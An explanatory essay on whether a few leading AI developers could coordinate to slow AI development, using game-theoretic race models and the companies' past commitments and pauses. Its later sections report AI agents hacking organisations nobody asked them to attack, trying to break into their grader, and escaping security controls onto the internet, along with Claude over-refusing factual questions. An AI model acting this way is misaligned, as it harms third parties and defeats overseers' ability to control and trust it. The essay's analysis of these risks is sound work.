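# Could a few leading AI developers coordinate to prevent dangerous AI outcomes?

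## Who would coordinate, and what could they do together?

Coordination among leading artificial intelligence (AI) developers means that the few companies building the most capable AI systems act together to keep those systems from causing a catastrophe. A company that slows down alone to make its systems safer may fall behind a less careful rival, but companies that slow down together keep their relative positions. Since only a handful of companies set the pace of AI development, a few decisions might be enough to change it. It is much less clear whether these companies could reach an agreement, keep it, and make it effective despite everyone else who builds AI.

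### The companies at the front

The leading developers are the companies whose models are the most capable or only months behind. In late 2026, they are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models it runs on; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), are close behind.

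The Intelligence Index gives a rough idea of how far apart the developers are. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles this score from nine sets of tests in science, coding, office work and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in November with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came next with 62, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At the start of September, on an older version of the index, models from Meta and SpaceXAI scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Anthropic's best model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). OpenAI has since released stronger models.

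Other measures rank the developers differently. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, used the capabilities index of the research institute Epoch AI, which put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 before either company had released its November model. In a ranking by users' votes for the last week of November, reported in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google held the top three places and Meta the fourth, though votes measure what people like more than what a model can do. Still, the same five developers keep appearing. All five also signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The only other signatory, Nvidia, is there mainly as a chipmaker.

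Membership can change quickly, however. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six companies with a model above 50 on the index as it then stood, up from two in early June. One of the six was the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 ranked third overall.

The group is so small mainly because building a leading model costs so much. Pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge amount of data, is the slowest and most expensive part, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains, and it ties up many specialised chips. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November, in the largest first sale of shares in history. Not all of that will go on computing, but it suggests how much a newcomer would have to raise. The best chips are also scarce. Few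 firms can design or make them, and the United States restricts their export to China, a policy that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants to keep in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Few people know how to train models at this scale, and they move among the same companies. John Schulman, for example, co-founded OpenAI, moved to Anthropic, and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, a smaller developer.

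### What they would be trying to prevent

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend. A very capable but badly aligned system works effectively towards the wrong thing. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. Amodei heads one of the companies concerned, and nobody can check his forecast in advance, but it illustrates what people in the field mean by loss of control, a state in which humans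 can no longer correct or stop a system. Alignment alone might not prevent this. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

Catastrophic misuse can occur without misalignment, when a system does exactly what its user wants and the user wants a biological weapon or a crippling cyberattack. Amodei points out that whether this can happen depends on the safeguards developers build in and how they test them.

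The remaining danger is a race that leaves no time for alignment research, safeguards and testing, which makes the other two dangers more likely. As a remedy, the companies now discuss pacing, which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei thinks the same proposal made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that spending an extra year or two on them could greatly reduce the risk.

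The question is urgent to him because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. In its full form, no human takes part. A model writes the code and runs the experiments for its successor, the successor does the same work faster, and so on. This could overwhelm the people in charge. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer needs 12 months to build its next model and that each new model halves the time needed for the one after it. New models would arrive after 12, 18, 21, 22.5 and 23.25 months, and every later one would arrive before month 24. Limits on chips and the time experiments take would slow real progress, so these figures are not a prediction.

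With the same figures, the gap in models between two developers can grow even while the lead stays the same. A lead here is the time a slower developer would need, at full speed, to reach the capability a faster one has now. If a rival follows the same path three months behind, its models arrive after 15, 21 and 24 months. At month 18 the leader is one model ahead. At month 23.25 it has five new models and the rival has two, though the lead is still three months. If each model is much stronger than the last, a modest lead in time could become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals, whether companies or states. A developer that believes this has reason to race for the advantage and to fear that somebody else will get it.

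### Four routes

The most direct way for developers to coordinate is to agree to limit the pace of AI development. OpenAI's November statement could be the basis for such an agreement. The company proposes a series of capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability that a model may not pass until its developer has shown that specified safeguards are in place. It would define them mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor what its model does.

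Developers could also jointly press governments to set rules that bind everyone. In a small example, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They signed as individuals and did not ask for a slowdown itself.

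A third possibility is a joint pivotal act, meaning a single action, usually taken with advanced AI, that puts a lasting end to the danger of others building catastrophic AI. In a hypothetical example, the leading developers pool their computing power and use their best systems to disable every large training run in the world that they have not approved. This goes far beyond anything in Amodei's essays. He expects well-made AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, but such a defence would leave those others free to keep building.

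Finally, the AI systems might make agreements themselves. For example, two rival developers' systems could each be able to inspect the other's code, and each could be built to refuse to help train a successor if the other would also refuse. Theorists call a stable outcome among such programs a program equilibrium. The July attack is some evidence that AI systems can act together without being told to. But those agents all came from one company, and they cooperated on something the company did not want.

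### Three tests

For any of these routes to work, the parties must be able to agree on it, the arrangement must last, and it must also reach those who never agreed to it.

To reach an agreement, the companies need common terms, which they have only begun to look for. OpenAI wants thresholds based mainly on perplexity. Amodei also favours capability thresholds, but La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he would add a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could produce its own successor without human involvement. Each company will tend to prefer the measure that burdens it least, so even people who want the same result may be slow to agree. Competition law is a further obstacle because it limits what rivals may agree among themselves.

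An agreement lasts if no party gains by breaking it, openly or secretly. That depends on whether the parties can check on each other. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. The blogger thezvi is sceptical in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He sees no way to write a requirement for risk reports that Meta, SpaceXAI, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would find hard to game if they chose to, and he thinks the evaluators have so far received less access than the companies promised. If an agreement holds only among parties acting in good faith, each has a reason to doubt the others.

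A private pact looks weakest in its reach. Developers outside it keep working at full speed, so the leading developers can safely give up only as much time as they are ahead. Law reaches further because it binds every company in a country, whether or not the company agreed, but it does not apply abroad unless other governments join. A pivotal act would reach everyone, by design and without their consent, which is also why it would be so hard to agree on. Pacts among AI systems would bind only the systems that took part, and would be worth having only if those systems were already aligned.

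### What small numbers change

A small group of developers is easier to assemble and to monitor than a large one. If every developer must check every other, three developers make 3 pairs, five make 10 and twenty make 190. Unanimous agreement also becomes less likely as the group grows. If each company had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a given agreement, independently of the others, all the members would accept it 73 per cent of the time in a group of three, 59 per cent in a group of five and 12 per cent in a group of twenty. Companies do not decide independently, which may help. When Amodei called for pacing in September, the heads of three other labs endorsed the idea within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) calls those three and Amodei's company the four biggest AI labs.

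But one refusal matters more in a small group. If one of three leading developers stays out of a pact, it is well placed to take the customers, staff and perhaps the technological advantage that the other two give up. It knows this, and can demand major concessions for joining. And if the danger comes from whichever developer moves fastest, the other two may reduce the risk very little by slowing down while the third carries on.

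A small group also draws an objection from developers left out of it. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, complained that a handful of powerful companies in one country would set the standards and the speed limit for everybody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Cohere gains from open competition, so he is not neutral. But his complaint bears on whether a pact would work, because outsiders who see the rules as a cartel's have little reason to follow them.

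### Sharing research and giving up speed

Some forms of cooperation require developers to give up much more than others. In September, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relayed a report that the three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks. This kind of cooperation requires little sacrifice, because a developer that tells its rivals how it detects deception in a model loses few customers, and it benefits if their models become less likely to cause an accident that discredits the whole industry. Companies can therefore share safety research for selfish reasons, so the fact that several do is weak evidence that they would also slow down AI development.

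Pausing can put a developer behind its competitors. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and security. Smaller research runs continue and will recover part of the lost time, according to UA.News. Six weeks is a long time at the current pace of releases. In July, four companies released leading models within eight days. In November, Anthropic's newest model replaced Google's at the top of the Intelligence Index, and OpenAI then came within three points of it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. It says it did so "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

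Some measures fall in between. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, hoping to establish a common measure of progress, although competitors can use the figures. Embedded evaluators don't slow a developer much, but they see its trade secrets, and thezvi thinks this is why even well-meaning companies haven't given them full access.

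## Why do developers race, and would similar values stop them?

A developer that fears an AI catastrophe may still race, because it would rather build powerful AI itself than leave it to a rival. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model of such a race to work out how much safety the competitors would sacrifice, and how much it would help if they cared less about which of them won.

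### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

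A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone's capability is public and that the best team is ahead of the second by a gap D. This gap is like a lead, but in units of safety instead of time: D is how much safety the second team would have to give up to draw level. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can stay behind. The leader then succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. Or the second team can cut its own safety to just under s − D, win the race, and expect almost s − D. It has no reason to cut if

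s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1. The second team would undercut it if it were any more careful. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team reduces its safety slightly in response to the other, until neither gains by reducing it further.

When the leader's advantage is D = 0.2 and e = 1, losing is worth nothing to the second team, so it would drop every precaution to win. The leader has to cut its safety level to s = 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If D stays the same but e = 0.4, the leader can choose s = 0.5. The second team then expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from losing and at most 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from winning, so it gains nothing by cutting precautions to overtake the leader. If e = 0.2, the leader can be completely safe, because the second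 team expects 0.8 from losing and at most 0.8 from winning.

Similar values make the race safer, but the closer the race, the more similar they have to be. The leader takes every precaution only if enmity is no greater than the capability gap, D. If D were 0.05 and enmity were 0.2, the leader would choose a safety level of s = 0.25, with a 75 per cent chance of disaster. The leading developers are close together on most measures of capability. Nobody knows how to convert points on an index into D, but if D is small, the developers would have to be almost indifferent about which of them wins for the leader to take every precaution.

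### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues then let capabilities vary. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, ability matters more than cutting corners and the race is safer. If μ is close to 0, nobody takes any precautions. For μ = 1 and public capabilities, their formula gives these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
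|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Extra teams add danger because they shrink the average gap between the top two, from a third of the capability range with two teams to a sixth with five. Five teams with half the maximum enmity run about the same risk as two teams with the maximum. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity through joint projects and common aims.

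The model's most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can increase the danger. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, both choose complete safety if neither knows any capability, even its own. The chance of disaster is 33 per cent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if all capabilities are public. A team that knows nothing must consider every possible gap, so a small cut in safety is unlikely to decide the race, whereas a team that sees a rival right behind it knows that a cut will. But when both enmity and μ are low, public capabilities can be safer than private ones. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

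By Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning, OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity could make the race worse by revealing how close its rivals are. But each team in their model acts alone. Developers that want an agreement need to know something about one another, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can hinder the trust this requires.

### What the model leaves out

In a winner-take-all race, the first developer to build AI takes the only prize and the race ends, but real developers release one model after another and earn money from each. *To regulate or not* (2019) comes closer to reality by dividing the race into many rounds of development. Participants that follow safety procedures pay for them and move at normal speed. Participants that ignore them move faster but may have an accident that destroys what they have gained. Since the accident hurts only the careless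 participant, even a selfish participant can have a reason to be careful. This seems to fit a security breach that drives away a company's customers, but it fits poorly with a disaster that strikes everyone, because a careful developer would suffer as much as a careless one.

Developers could also make the race safer by agreeing to share profits, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the race model. Suppose two developers care only about profit, so e = 1, and each promises the other a quarter of its winnings. Winning is now worth three quarters of the prize and losing is worth a quarter, so losing is a third as good as winning. This is equivalent to an enmity of two thirds. With D = 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The improvement is modest, but it doesn't require either developer to change its values. Enmity in the model covers every reason to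 prefer winning, including money and prestige, so developers can reduce some of it by negotiating.

The assumption that developers know the risk is harder to defend. Nobody knows how much testing gives a 90 per cent chance of success, so developers have to guess, and they may guess in their own favour. Suppose two developers want exactly the same thing and so have no enmity, but each thinks that its own AI would be safe with probability 0.9 and the other's with probability 0.6. Each then values the other's victory only two thirds as much as its own, so they will behave as if they had an enmity of one third.

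Finally, in the model, a disaster is never worse for a developer than losing to a hated rival. A developer that expects a disaster to cause human extinction would consider it worse than losing, and if a disaster would be bad enough, racing may not be worthwhile even for a selfish developer.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, even if it is certain that the others will hold back, yet all would be better off if they all held back than if they all raced. In an assurance game, each developer prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the others will too. In both games, the worst outcome for a developer is to hold back alone.

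In one example of an assurance game, a developer gets 4 if all hold back, 3 if it races while the others hold back, 2 if it races and at least one other does too, and 0 if it holds back while another races. Let p be its confidence that all the others will hold back. Holding back has an expected value of 4p, and racing has one of 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is therefore better if the developer is more than two-thirds confident that all the others will do the same.

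Coordination gets harder as the group grows. Suppose each developer thinks each of the others has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back. With three developers, the chance that both of the others hold back is 81 per cent, which is high enough for each to hold back too. With five, the chance that all four others hold back is 66 per cent, which is just too low, so all five race even though they would rather all hold back.

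The result is sensitive to the value of racing while the others hold back. If that were worth 3.5 instead of 3, a developer would need to be 80 per cent confident that all the others would hold back before doing so itself. With three developers, it would barely have that confidence, and with four it would not. If the value were above 4, a developer would race however confident it was in the others, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

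*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how bad a disaster would have to be for holding back to make sense. It models two states, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses. A safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster brings a loss of C, which can be more than 1. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of disaster, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Suppose the states are equally capable, each gets nothing if the other wins, and there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. By the paper's formulas, both states are then bound to race if C is below 0.76, and each will pause even if the other races if C is above 2.16. In between, they are in an assurance game, where each does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. The paper is a preprint that has not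 been peer reviewed. It models states, but the arithmetic would be the same for two companies.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite, that the players race however large the catastrophe would be. Because the catastrophe would strike them all, it cancels out when a player compares going first with waiting. This is right if waiting does nothing to prevent the catastrophe, as when a developer is sure its rival will release an equally dangerous system next month. But if the rival might hold back as well, waiting is less likely to end in catastrophe than going first, so the size of the catastrophe affects the choice. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much one developer's restraint affects what the others do. A single company has more of this influence in a group of three or five than in a crowded industry.

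### What is winning worth?

Whether states race depends as much on the prize for winning as on the fear of disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if a state gets 0.3 instead of nothing when its rival wins safely, the two thresholds fall from 0.76 and 2.16 to 0.23 and 1.22, so it takes much less fear to make both sides pause.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual case for racing before arguing against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Supporters of racing think that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, and that a country's security and prosperity depend on who controls it. They also think that somebody else is already racing or soon will be. Some add that AGI would bring great benefits, and that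 it is better to have them sooner. Others point out that alignment researchers need capable models to study and to use in their work, so slowing AI down would also slow their research. Amodei's view that pacing made little sense in 2023 relies on similar reasoning.

If all this is right, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign payoffs of 3 each if both sides hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They revise these payoffs as they go through their objections.

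Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first argue that a race would be more dangerous than its supporters think. Alignment would deal with only one of the catastrophes they foresee. People could still misuse AGI, and a country that was falling behind could still start a war before its rival could dominate it. A race also reduces the time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. And testing for danger does little good if a developer that finds some can't stop without falling behind. They therefore reduce the payoff from a general race from 2 to 1.

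They also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers. A small lead might not be enough. In their example, a developer might need AI at level 30 while its competitors were at level 15. It is hard to get that far ahead because catching up is easier than pushing forward, and competitors can train their models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. On a five-level security scale, where the top level would keep out the best-equipped state attackers, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. Rivals that feared domination might also resort to sabotage. Very rapid self-improvement could widen the gap before anyone caught up, but would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the winning system. For these reasons, the payoff from racing alone drops from 4 to 3.

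Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but it still has a slight advantage under their payoffs at this stage. Racing is as good as holding back if the other side holds back (3 either way), and better if the other side races (1 against 0). Only their last revision produces an assurance game, by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the dangers further and build trust. With those payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a developer who thinks the other side is more than one-third likely to do the same.

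They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but the order of the payoffs changes at this step too. This step also relies more than any other on what they want to establish, since restraint is worth 5 only if the cooperation works. Their argument is a good reason to cooperate for rivals that already can, but it is less useful to rivals that don't know how to begin.

Their objections mostly concern states, and some apply less well to companies. A company that came second would not be conquered, but it could lose its customers and investors even if no one achieved a decisive strategic advantage. A company that did achieve one would still have to deal with a government, which makes total victory less plausible for a company than for a superpower. States and companies both risk losing control of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum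 and Dung, 2026) points out that at most one side can win such a race, while all of humanity could lose it.

### Which game are the developers in?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which AI would be safer if every company slowed down, but any company that slowed down alone would risk defeat. This description fits an assurance game as well as a prisoner's dilemma. To tell which game it is, one would have to know whether a company would slow down if it were sure its rivals would too.

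In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that the company expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A player in an assurance game would give the same answer. But this is an expectation, not a promise, and it applies only once there are systems for verifying a slowdown, which do not exist yet. Several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, would also have to stop under the same conditions. Favaro and Clark warn that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever carries on in secret could inherit the lead. If that incentive outweighs the benefits of a joint slowdown, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma instead.

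Anthropic also gave up little by making the offer. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had confidentially filed for a share sale only a week earlier, and that some observers wondered whether its warning was partly meant to stir up interest. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused the company of using safety to bring in rules that would slow its rivals, which Anthropic denies. Neither suspicion proves that the offer is insincere, but its conditions may never be met, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if they were.

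Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of low enmity. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models, in addition to its six-week delay in pretraining. Anthropic is doing both without waiting for its rivals, which seems to go further than its June offer. But the race model predicts that even a leader that would hate to lose will give up some of its lead for safety, and Anthropic was at or near the front when it announced these measures. Slowing down after falling behind would be stronger evidence of low enmity.

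OpenAI's position is consistent with either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In June it argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. In November it called for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety would not be at a disadvantage. A developer in an assurance game would welcome such rules because they would give it confidence in the others. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome them, because it would gain more from the others being stopped from racing than it would lose by being stopped itself. Support for binding rules is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would keep a voluntary agreement that it could break undetected.

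Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, thinks that people make coordination sound harder than it is (*An easy coordination problem?*, 2026). She points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk. If the four of them talked and decided that they wanted to pause together, she doubts that they would fail. She argues that they are rich, powerful and clever enough to win over the other people they needed and find ways to check on one another. She thinks they would also need the agreement of China's leader, and that they could talk and bargain with him. She suspects that they haven't tried very hard.

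The executives quickly endorsed pacing in September, after what Berkowitz describes as years of feuds. This supports Grace's view that getting the leaders to agree in public was not the obstacle many people had supposed. Her claim that the rest would follow once they wanted it is harder to support.

Some readers replied that the executives have less power than she supposes. Investors and boards support them because they expect better AI, and may stop if they don't get it. Musk has more control over his company than the other executives have over theirs, but he also depends on investors who expect growth. The sums involved make this a serious objection. Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. An executive who wanted to pause might have to persuade shareholders who bought shares hoping for rapid progress.

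Other replies question what the executives want. Some executives may talk about catastrophe mainly because it makes their products sound powerful, while others may fear it and still prefer the gamble. Suppose two companies can each have half the world's resources for certain, or can race, with a 49 per cent chance each of getting everything and a 2 per cent chance of destroying the world. If everything is worth 1 and half is worth 0.50, sharing is slightly better than racing, which has an expected value of 0.49. But an executive who badly wants to be in charge might value half at only 0.4, and would then prefer to race. Better coordination wouldn't solve this, because at least one executive doesn't want what the others are offering.

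Verification may also be harder than Grace suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called Anthropic's proposal an extremely complex process of arms control, and Favaro and Clark themselves note that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Rough checks could perhaps be enough for four executives who trusted one another, but these four have less reason to trust each other. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI together and then fell out, so one agreement between them has already failed.

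All this suggests that a developer faces an assurance game if it takes the danger as seriously as its leaders say it does, and a prisoner's dilemma if it cares mainly about beating the others. If one of three companies would race whatever the others did, the other two can't be confident that everyone will hold back, and by the payoffs above they should race too. Agreement among the most worried developers is therefore not enough if the least worried one is just as capable.

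### Values, estimates and distrust

A developer may refuse to slow down because it wants to be the one that succeeds, because it believes its own AI would be safer than a rival's, or because it wants a joint slowdown but expects the others to cheat. These reasons are hard to tell apart from outside.

Similar values help only with enmity, and only if they make each developer content to see the others succeed. Two companies that both want to dominate the industry have the same goal, but that goal creates high enmity between them. If developers would not be content with a rival's success, a share of the profits or a say in how the winner uses its AI might reduce the enmity.

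If two developers disagreed about whose safety methods worked but could agree on tests to find out, the one with worse results would have less reason to think that the world needed it to win. But the tests could also show that one developer really is more dangerous than the rest, which would make the others keener to stay ahead of it.

Anthropic's offer uses verification to address distrust, which does the most damage when some enmity remains. In the race model, a trailing team with no enmity gains nothing by undercutting a careless leader on safety, because it could win only by being even more careless. A team that minds losing may undercut the leader anyway. Whether repeated dealings and the detection of cheating could keep such teams honest is a separate question. But even a little distrust can be enough to cause a race. In the earlier example, all five developers prefer a joint slowdown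 to any other outcome and are 90 per cent sure of each rival, yet they still race.

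## What have the leading developers agreed and done so far?

Developers unsure whether to trust one another can look at how each has behaved. A kept promise is good evidence of restraint if keeping it put the company at a disadvantage. The leading developers have made many safety promises since 2018, but few that would slow them down.

### Promises before 2026

The most far-reaching promise came from OpenAI in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. If a project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. In the race model, a second team that did this would leave the race, which would let the leader take more precautions. But the promise bound only OpenAI, which would also decide whether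 a rival qualified. OpenAI has never publicly acted on it. In its November 2026 statement, it did not renew the promise and argued that developers must keep competing while they work out common standards.

Joint organisations have required less of their members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share safety research and develop standards, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Under a 2025 agreement, members also share information about weaknesses and threats. Competitors can evidently keep a joint organisation going for years. But the Forum doesn't limit what members train or release, so none of them has had to choose between staying in it and keeping up with competitors.

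Also in July 2023, seven companies, including the Forum's founders, made eight promises to the White House. These included letting outside experts test their models before release and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored all 16 on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. For protecting weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe, but rivals can't rely much on a promise that nobody outside the company can check.

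At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. They also agreed to publish their plans by February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then, which it finished in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing the model's full safety report, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

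The closest cooperation between two leading developers came in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 model to be at least as well aligned as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help testers who posed as people with harmful aims. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one set of factual tests, apparently to avoid giving wrong answers. Such tests could correct a developer that overrates its own safety and underrates its rival's, a mistake that has the same effect as enmity in the race model. Both companies risked some embarrassment, but neither revealed an unreleased model or delayed anything.

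### The promise Anthropic took back

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to pause development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It dropped this promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how its precautions grow with its models' abilities. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

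If Anthropic were two months ahead and couldn't show that its next model was safe, the new policy would have it delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it had used up the two months. If it had no lead, it would not have to delay at all. The leader in the race model behaves similarly, trading its advantage for safety until the advantage runs out. The change is defensible if a lone pause would only put a less careful developer in front. But Anthropic had made a promise that would have been hard to keep and withdrew it before it had to act on it, and rivals will remember that when it makes another. Its offer in June to slow down if others verifiably did the same fits the new policy, since both depend on what competitors do.

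However, Anthropic has held back finished models. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October, Amodei defended the company's record by pointing out that it had held back its Mythos model for four months. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Amodei also told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the new technology was.

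Both delays cost Anthropic potential revenue, and according to Amodei, the Mythos delay also reduced its lead. But a developer that delays a release can still use the model in its own research. The delay therefore protects the public from misuse but does not necessarily slow the development of the next model or recursive self-improvement, which depends on what happens inside the company.

### Pauses after the summer's accidents

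The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July was the first of several incidents that leading developers disclosed. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta reported in August that its Muse model had hacked another company. In September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Four leading developers had disclosed much the same problem within about two months, which gave them an obvious occasion to stop together, but OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work separately.

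For two weeks, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

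In September, another of OpenAI's internal models got past security controls and onto the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to Business Standard. On 28 September it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had already said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, the Associated Press reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

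OpenAI says the September pause hurt it competitively, but its November statement does not quantify the harm or give the length of the pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, around the time of the pause, and Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models in mid-October. The pause may have reduced OpenAI's sales and delayed its progress by some weeks, but at the end of November it was still among the leaders, close behind Anthropic on the Intelligence Index.

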